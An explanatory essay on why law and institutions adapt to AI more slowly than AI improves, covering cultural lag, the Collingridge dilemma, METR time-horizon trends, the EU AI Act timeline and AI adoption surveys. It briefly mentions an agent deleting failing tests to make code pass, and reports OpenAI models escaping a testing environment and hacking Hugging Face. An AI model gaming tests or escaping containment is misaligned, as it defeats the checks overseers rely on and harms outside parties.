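# Why society and policy adapt to AI more slowly than AI changes, and how far better information can help

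## The argument and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities within months, while the laws, organisations and habits around them usually change over years. Sociologists use the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the matching change in customs, institutions and law. Legal scholars call it the "pacing problem" when a technology changes faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. Both terms are older than today's AI systems, but people who work on AI policy often use them. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, Lan Xue, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, calls the difference in speed "probably the greatest challenge" to practical and effective governance.

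Better measurement and reporting should remove most of the delay if governments respond late because they do not know what AI can do, but will remove only some of it if they respond late for other reasons.

### Four separate claims

The more pessimistic argument consists of four claims: society changes slowly whatever the technology; governments often make technology policy badly; good information about AI therefore helps but is far from enough; and fast AI progress creates work for governments even if the systems are safe and nobody misuses them.

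The "therefore" is justified only if much of the delay remains after the people in charge know what is happening, and whether it does is an empirical question. If a society is slow and its technology policy poor because nobody has the facts, information would fix both.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews some of the usual explanations for bad policy. Detailed rules for a young technology can lock early assumptions into law. Companies with much at stake also have stronger reasons to influence rule-makers than scattered consumers do, a point that goes back to the economist George Stigler. A shortage of facts explains only part of these problems. An independent source of expertise would help an official who depends on a company for technical advice, but it probably would not help one who hopes to work for that company next year.

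The claim about extra governance work needs three definitions. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example to write software that locks a hospital out of its patient records. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of use. If the hospital kept offline copies of its records, the same software would do less damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to changing the AI systems themselves.

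AI could go badly in ways other than misuse and misalignment. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, treats the concentration of power among a few people as a separate category of bad outcomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds questions such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources beyond Earth. Forethought argues that AI that does what its makers want could help with some of these problems but would not settle all of them, and that the problems would arrive faster than existing institutions can deliberate.

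That version of the claim depends on a forecast that AI will compress about a century of technological progress into a few years. A more modest version doesn't need that forecast. Even warehouse robots that work exactly as intended can cut workers' hours, and somebody then has to decide who bears the loss.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn set out the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material culture (houses, machines, factories, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, beliefs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material conditions. When material culture changes, adaptive culture often changes only later, and the two fit poorly in the meantime. Ogburn treated a lag as a length of time and tried to measure one.

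Ogburn's main case was workplace accidents in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, under which an injured worker sued whoever was at fault, worked fairly well. Machine industry made accidents frequent, but courts did not hold an employer liable if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early years, so he estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying a death rate of about one per thousand, taken from 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men then in industrial work. He concluded that the country had needed workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers almost automatically, since some time between 1850 and 1870. Apart from a few narrow schemes, no state had such a law in force before 1910. By 1915, 22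 states had one, and by 1921, 42 did. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

Ignorance explains little of the delay in American workers' compensation, at least towards the end. Germany had a compensation plan in 1884, as Ogburn pointed out, so American legislators could have copied a working model for some thirty years. He gave other reasons for the delay. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers felt the need for the change, but the legislators who had to vote for it also represented people who would pay and not benefit. People also grow attached to established institutions and defend them.

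Ogburn's method has a weakness. The end of the lag can be dated from the laws that states passed, but dating its beginning requires a judgement about when they should have passed them. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, a thesis on the hypothesis and its critics, Osborne finds that the hypothesis presumes that the parts of a culture ought to fit together and that change is progress. He adds that Ogburn's choice of cases is biased. Ogburn had conceded some of this, warning that not every proposed reform is an improvement and that whether a lag exists is often a matter of opinion. He also did not think that technology always leads. *Cultural Lag*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, mentions his example of early Buddhist India, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture. The objection also applies to AI, because anyone who says that the law lags behind AI already has some idea of which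 law the country ought to have, and people disagree about that for reasons other than speed.

### The dilemma of control

To steer a technology, a society must know that it does harm and be able to change it. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions rarely coincide. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course but cannot know enough about the harm to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

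A technology becomes harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it. Groups with a stake in keeping it also obstruct control, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains. Better forecasting would help with the early ignorance, but it would help with the later resistance only by allowing a government to act before that resistance forms. A closely related problem is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on limited evidence, which risks bad rules, and waiting, which risks acting too late.

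Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology under control, although writers who cite his dilemma often leave them out. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping multiple technical options open, managing how a technology becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few very large plants that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has power, and doubt that these still hold in present-day science and technology. The dilemma is probably best read as a common tendency, stronger for some technologies than for others.

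### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is narrower than cultural lag, since it concerns only law and oversight. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert edited a book on it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). According to Andrew Askland's introduction, Gary Marchant argues in his chapter that the gap is widening because several technologies have improved exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react than they were some decades ago. Lawmakers also tend to write laws as if the world will not change. As a result, according to the abstract of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

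Marchant cites American air-quality legislation as an example of a law written for a static world. Congress tied certain requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in it, even though the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Congress could have foreseen the problem from the statute itself, without any new science.

Askland gives information a larger role. He argues that lawmakers and judges apply principles to facts, and cannot apply them well if they misunderstand the facts. He wants them to follow a technology from the research stage onward, because learning about it just before it reaches the market is harder and causes delay.

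Some writers doubt that the difference in speed matters so much. *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, an online essay, argues that policy deals with the effects of technology on people and so need not move as fast as the technology. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has used its existing powers to act against deceptive claims by AI companies, and long-standing discrimination law covers discrimination by means of AI. This argument is reasonable when AI is used to do something already illegal, but it is weaker when nobody has clearly broken a rule, as with the warehouse workers who lose hours.

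### The information deficit model

The information deficit model is the assumption that people and governments act badly mainly because they lack facts. Scholars of science communication use the term mostly to criticise experts who expected public opposition to fade once the public understood the science. Genus and Stirling mention that in 2000 a House of Lords committee recognised citizens' distrust of established scientific institutions, after controversies and crises had raised doubts about whether science was accountable and independent. More facts from the same institutions would not have answered those doubts. Still, the criticism can go too far, because people have to know about a change before they can respond to it.

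The four ideas imply different outcomes if every official learned tomorrow everything that anyone can know about some technology. On the information deficit model, sensible policy would soon follow. For Collingridge, the outcome would depend on the technology's age, because the important effects of a young technology might still be unknowable, while officials dealing with an established one would face organised resistance. The pacing problem would ease a little, but a bill would still have to go through the same committees and courts. Ogburn's lag would probably shrink least, because it extends beyond government to habits and loyalties that briefing officials would not change.

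### Three lags in one technology

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) writes about embodied AI, meaning industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Liu defines governance lag as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in the use of these machines and an institutional response able to deal with the consequences. Liu divides this lag into three parts according to where it occurs.

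Observational lag is the time it takes for the spread of the machines, and their effect on particular tasks, to become reliably visible. Official statistics are poor at showing these changes. Factories worldwide had 177 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over. A warehouse may start using robots for internal transport while its staff continue picking and packing, and employment statistics will record no change because everyone still has a job.

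Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected.

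The three often occur in that order, with poor visibility weakening the response and a weak response worsening the losses, but Liu stresses that they don't have to. Workers can wait for support even when the government is fully aware of the robots, and institutions can remain badly matched to the problem despite adequate data. A quick response can also be misleading, since a government may act quickly on the machines it knows about while its reporting rules cover only a small share of all machines. Liu offers this as a framework for measurement, and describes the most general kinds of embodied AI as still largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage. The framework's main implication for the question of information is that better data would affect observational lag directly and the other two only indirectly.

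### From a technical change to an adapted institution

A finer division breaks the response to a single problem into six stages. Someone notices the change, decision-makers believe it, and it becomes a priority. Someone with authority then decides what to do, organisations carry out the decision, and they later revise it as the technology changes.

Suppose software that can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech becomes cheap in a country where banks let customers move money by phone after a computer recognises their voice. The table follows this invented case through the first five steps, with an invented chance of success at each.

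| Step | In the example | Chance | With perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | A fraud analyst at one bank links a run of thefts to copied voices | 0.5 | 1 |
| Decision-makers believe it | The banking regulator accepts the analyst's explanation | 0.5 | 1 |
| It becomes a priority | The regulator puts it ahead of other work, such as a lender in trouble | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Someone with authority decides | The regulator's board forbids banks to rely on voice recognition alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
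| Organisations carry it out | Banks replace their telephone systems and inspectors check them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five succeed | Customers are safer | about 0.02 | 0.075 |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.01875, or about 2%. Perfect information makes the first two steps certain and raises the result to 7.5%, which is four times higher but still low. The table has no figure for revision, but revision matters too, because if thieves learn to defeat the replacement check and nobody updates the rule, the country is no better protected than when it began.

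The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. Better information can never raise the total above the product of the steps it doesn't affect, which here is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If noticing and believing each had a chance of 0.1 and the other three steps 0.9 each, perfect information would raise the total from under 1% to about 73%, and the information deficit model would be nearly right. Optimists and pessimists about information therefore disagree largely about which steps fail in real cases.

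The steps also may not be independent. Good evidence of large losses may convince the regulator that the problem exists and also make it a higher priority. If the evidence doubled the chance of priority to 0.6, the total chance would reach 15%. The order of the steps can change too. For example, a scandal can make voice fraud a priority before anyone has established how common it is.

Regulators also usually try again after a failed attempt, so the usual result is delay rather than permanent failure. If the regulator made one independent attempt a year, the average wait would be about 53 years at the original odds and about 13 with perfect information. But real attempts are not independent. A bank that lobbied successfully against the rule last year will probably lobby again, so the wait with perfect information could be much longer than 13 years.

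## The pace of AI compared with the pace of lawmaking

The voice-fraud example used invented numbers, but real ones exist for the pace of both AI and lawmaking. Researchers regularly measure how fast AI improves, and there are recorded dates for the history of the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the technology.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of software and machine-learning tasks and on 66 new, shorter ones. They then had AI models attempt the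 same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. The hour is the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner. Most of the original tasks were fairly short, taking METR's human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

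METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, or slightly more than tripled each year. Estimates from 2026 show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised estimates, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons of individual models changed much more.

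Nobody knows whether the four-month pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. But a METR review of internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points the other way. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

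### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months after the proposal, and during that time lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Most of its duties took effect later. An amending law changed the timetable in July 2026, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the current version.

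| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply, for example on social scoring | 46 |
| August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training content | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers | 64 |
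| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 80 |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 88 |

Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) notes that the first set of high-risk duties was due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline. Its recitals give two reasons for the postponement: technical standards were arriving late, and member states were behind in setting up enforcement authorities. Neither reason has much to do with ignorance about AI. The EU had completed four of the steps from a technical change to an adapted institution: noticing, believing, prioritising and deciding. It then got stuck on carrying out the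 decision.

The Omnibus also shows that EU legislation can take much less than 40 months. It took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. Postponing a duty is easier than creating one, since the companies concerned rarely object, but the Omnibus also created some new duties. It added a ninth banned practice to the original eight, covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, that ban takes effect in December 2026.

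The EU adopted the AI Act faster than it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the EU adopted it 51 months later, in April 2016. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, 38 months after it was proposed. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, 76 months after its proposal, and the AI Act's first high-risk duties will apply 80 months after the Act's proposal. Two laws are too few to settle whether EU lawmaking has slowed down, as Marchant believes American lawmaking has, but they give no sign of it. If the gap between technology and law is wider for AI than it was for personal data, the more likely cause is that AI changes faster.

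### How many doublings fit into one law

If a law takes 40 months and the horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon doubles 5.7 times in that period and grows about 52-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 10 times and grows about 1,000-fold.

The lower figure fits the drafting of the AI Act better, because most of the period from April 2021 to August 2024 came before the acceleration. The higher figure fits the next 40 months better, from the Act's entry into force in August 2024 to the first high-risk duties in December 2027. The EU will take as long to put these duties into effect as it took to make the law, but if the faster pace holds, AI will change far more in the second period.

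Faster lawmaking would narrow the gap but not close it. At the four-month pace, cutting a year from a 40-month legislative process would still leave time for a 128-fold change. Even passing a law as quickly as the Omnibus would leave time for a fourfold change.

### What a thousandfold change means

These multiples look alarming, and people often misread them. Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes METR's seven-month figure as AI getting twice as good in that time. METR measured only task length, and a doubling of task length doesn't correspond to a fixed improvement in how good a model is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming.

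Even within METR's own tasks, the same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

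The pace of AI progress also depends on the kind of task. Software tasks are well suited to training AI because a computer can automatically check whether the program works. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics in its analysis *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, included tasks requiring more judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

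Everyday work may lag further behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap is expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam extrapolates his benchmark figures from a different index of AI capability. But he also finds slower growth inside OpenAI. If he is right, the 1,000-fold figure overstates how much AI will change ordinary workplaces while a law is being prepared.

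These multiples don't measure harm. A thief who copies a customer's voice needs software that does one short task well, so doubling the length of task that AI can handle adds little to the danger. A cyberattack, by contrast, may need many steps, so a modest increase in that length could turn a failed break-in into a successful one. Hacking also resembles the software tasks on which AI improves fastest, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked. Task length is therefore probably a better guide to cyberattacks than to, for example, unfair hiring decisions. Harm also depends on who has access to the models and how well potential victims have protected themselves, neither of which changes at a regular rate.

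A law does not have to change whenever AI models do. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, with limited exceptions, and an employer who scans employees' faces for signs of boredom breaks that rule whether the software dates from 2021 or 2026. The number of doublings hardly matters for rules about effects, like this one, but it matters more for rules that rely on an assumption about the technology. For example, the Act generally exempts research and testing that take place before a company releases a model in Europe, which is sensible if a model can do little harm until customers have it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether regulators can use the Act against a breach that happened during testing. Lawmakers could better measure the pace of AI by counting how many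 such assumptions fail while a law is in preparation or in force, but nobody seems to publish such a count.

### What specialists and officials expect

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European specialists whether governments would keep up. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out where experts disagree and why, rather than to move them closer to agreement as an ordinary Delphi does. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Some joined only for the second round, so 29 took part in all.

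In the first round, 81% of participants thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. The rest chose the middle of the scale. They agreed much less about whether the AI Act's risk-based approach, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, would prove future-proof as general-purpose AI became more capable. About a third expected it to, about a quarter did not, and the others were neutral. One participant remarked that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and premature.

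In the second round, respondents rated what would keep the Act up to date. They ranked enforcement resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities first, with 84% rating them important, including 67% who rated them very important. Only 61% rated a technology-neutral definition of AI important, although this is one of the main ways European lawmakers keep a law from becoming outdated. The later postponement fits the respondents' emphasis on enforcement resources, since slow preparation by national authorities was one reason for it.

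The survey is weaker evidence about the future than the 81% suggests. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and people worried about regulation may have been more likely to respond. Industry gave just two responses in the first round and one in the second. The key statement also combined two claims, that AI would outpace governments and that gaps would result, so someone who expected AI to advance quickly but the law to be adequate had no clear way to answer. One respondent came close to that view, calling the idea that regulation lags behind innovation an old argument that is "not universally true" because laws such as the GDPR set expectations that new technologies have to meet.

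A more recent account is *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a September 2026 New York Times report by Satariano and Kang. The version in The Indian Express draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concludes that the gap between policymaking and technology is now one of the widest ever. Darren Jones, a British member of parliament who worked on technology policy in government, told the reporters, "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months".

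The claim that the gap is one of the widest ever makes sense only if it refers to how much the technology changes during the wait. The wait itself, 80 months from the AI Act's proposal to its first high-risk duties, is short compared with Ogburn's half-century for workers' compensation. Interviews cannot establish how much the technology changes, but they are better evidence of what happens inside governments. For example, the AI Act provides for a 60-member scientific panel to advise on the most capable models, but the panel had no members until June 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. The AI safety unit in the Commission office that enforces many of the rules has only about 40 people.

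Supporters of the Act told the reporters that it can evolve with the technology. Regulators may demand information from companies, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, order changes and ultimately block the model across Europe. They can use these powers on models developed after the EU passed the Act, without waiting for a new law. This is a good answer to the problem of AI's rapid doublings, provided the regulators have enough skilled staff to use the powers.

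The report's American example shows that writing a rule can take less time than adopting it. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, raised the matter with her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte during votes the same day, and the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later, a little more than one doubling time at the faster pace, the House had not voted on it.

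## How quickly people and organisations take up AI

A new AI model has little effect on the day its developer finishes it. Companies have to build products around it, people have to learn what it is good for, and organisations may have to rearrange their work before they gain much. The spread of a technology from invention into everyday use is called diffusion. If AI diffuses slowly, lawmakers may have more time than METR's doubling rates suggest.

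### From a new method to a changed organisation

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, brought together earlier research on how new technologies spread. The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts take it up first, a large middle group joins after seeing others benefit, and the holdouts follow slowly. People adopt sooner when the advantage is obvious, when the technology fits what they already do, and when they can try it cheaply.

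Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied this theory to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

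In a World Bank talk based on the essay, Narayanan divided the process into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new language model is a method, and a legal research tool built on it is a product. Early adoption begins when individual lawyers try the tool. Adaptation would include firms changing how they assign, check and bill for work, and courts deciding what lawyers may leave to a machine.

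Delays can occur at every stage. Researchers develop new methods more slowly when they concentrate on the same few ideas. Narayanan also argues that models can no longer improve much by learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

Turning a method into a product takes time because a model can be capable without being useful. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A product also has to be reliable. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task only 36% of the time.

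Early adoption depends on what users know about and bother to try. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. They report that almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chooses the model automatically. Much of the delay therefore came from the product's design, and OpenAI removed it with one release.

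Adaptation is harder to speed up because many people often have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the enormous costs of not modernising it are now apparent. Better information would help little here, since the people in charge already know about the problem.

### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

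The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled that measured productivity was growing slowly while microelectronics and other inventions were advancing rapidly. David looked for an explanation in the history of the dynamo, which generates electric current.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Electric power went on sale in the 1880s, but by 1900 it provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*, an online summary of David's argument. Until the 1910s, factories that switched to electricity mostly kept the old layout of shafts and belts and replaced only the steam engine.

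This substitution brought almost no measurable gain, as Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gain came when factories gave each machine its own small motor (the "unit drive"). Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them. But an owner whose steam-era building still worked had little reason to knock it down.

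Adopting a new technology can make productivity look worse for a while. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* points out that businesses spend money and working time on learning the technology before their output rises. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that a technology is useless. But a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same figures in its early years, so they are also weak evidence that large gains are coming.

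Some sceptics argued that the spread of electricity and computers had little in common, and David answered them with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. The comparison with AI has its own weakness, because nobody has to rebuild an office to use a chatbot. A delay of 40 years would therefore need other causes, such as professional rules or disputes about who is responsible for a mistake.

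New companies may also avoid having to convert old ways of working to AI. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised this possibility with Narayanan in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Mounk suggested that existing companies find it hard to reform themselves, but that companies designed around AI from the start might replace much more human judgement. If such companies drove older ones out of business, the economy could adapt faster than its existing companies do.

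### What the adoption surveys count

Recent surveys of AI use give figures from 18% to almost 90%, largely because they count different things. The main official American source is a Census Bureau survey of businesses, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper, analyses in detail. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cover individuals. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports on a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations.

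| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms that use AI in at least one business function | 18%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Allen | Individuals in the US who use generative AI for work | about 41%, November 2025 |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Individuals in the US who use generative AI at work or privately | 62%, May 2026 |
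| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89%, May to June 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents who credit AI with some of their organisation's profit | 37%, May to June 2026 |

The share of firms that use AI is low partly because most firms are small, and small firms use it less. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share is 50–60%. But a firm counts as using AI even if it does so in only one part of the business. Of the firms that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

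A change in survey wording makes AI use harder to compare over time. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", which includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against treating the jump at that point as pure growth.

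On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Firms' answers around the turn of the year had implied that it would reach 22% within six months. Their plans at the beginning of 2025 were also in line with adoption by the end of that June, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Asking firms about their plans therefore appears to be a good way for officials to predict how many will use AI six months later.

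The increase of four percentage points took eight months. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grew fourfold in the same period.

In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of work on their own, and scaling is the phase after experiments and pilots. About a fifth of all respondents said operating costs limited their use of AI, an obstacle that cheaper models could remove.

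The share of respondents who credit AI with at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes has barely changed since 2025, at 37%, although 80% say that AI has made them personally more productive. The survey's high performers, about 6% of respondents, attribute at least 5% of those earnings to AI, and they fundamentally redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. This fits David's account of the factories. However, the survey comes from a consulting firm that sells advice on such redesigns and so has an interest in this result, and all the figures are respondents' own estimates.

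The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use AI. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that an hour of work with AI is about 25% more productive, since 25% of 3.5% is 0.875%. At that rate, using AI for a fifth of all working hours would raise productivity by only 5%. The estimates predate the recent growth in agents, which may save more time per hour of use.

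### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Software development shows the difference between doing a task faster and producing more. AI use has spread further there than in most professions, and few regulations restrict it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

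In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the program, and delivering it, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility for it. AI mainly speeds up the writing. In the interview with Mounk, Narayanan estimated that each part is roughly a third of the work.

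His estimate lets us calculate how much output should rise. A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much code. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and the other two parts take as long as before, a project needs 2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 2.8) of its old time, or about 79%. The same team can then finish about 27% more projects, which is close to the 30% rise in releases. The match is partly luck, because the thirds are a rough guess and 180% is the top of a range, but the calculation shows why a very large gain on one task can become a modest gain overall. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 50%.

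Narayanan and Kapoor add that better models alone will not overcome the limits on deciding and delivering, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Some of the delivery work is testing that an agent might learn to do, and a company could decide to let it. Accountability seems most likely to stay with people, since customers and courts will want somebody to answer for a failure.

### The fast cases

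Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. It notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of comparison misleading because Instagram is of little use until a person's friends join, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. They also note that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, and that two months is far too short for people to change how they work. ChatGPT's growth since then weakens their point that it slowed down after the first rush of curious users. Their point about working habits still holds, because a weekly user may ask for one recipe or do half their job with it.

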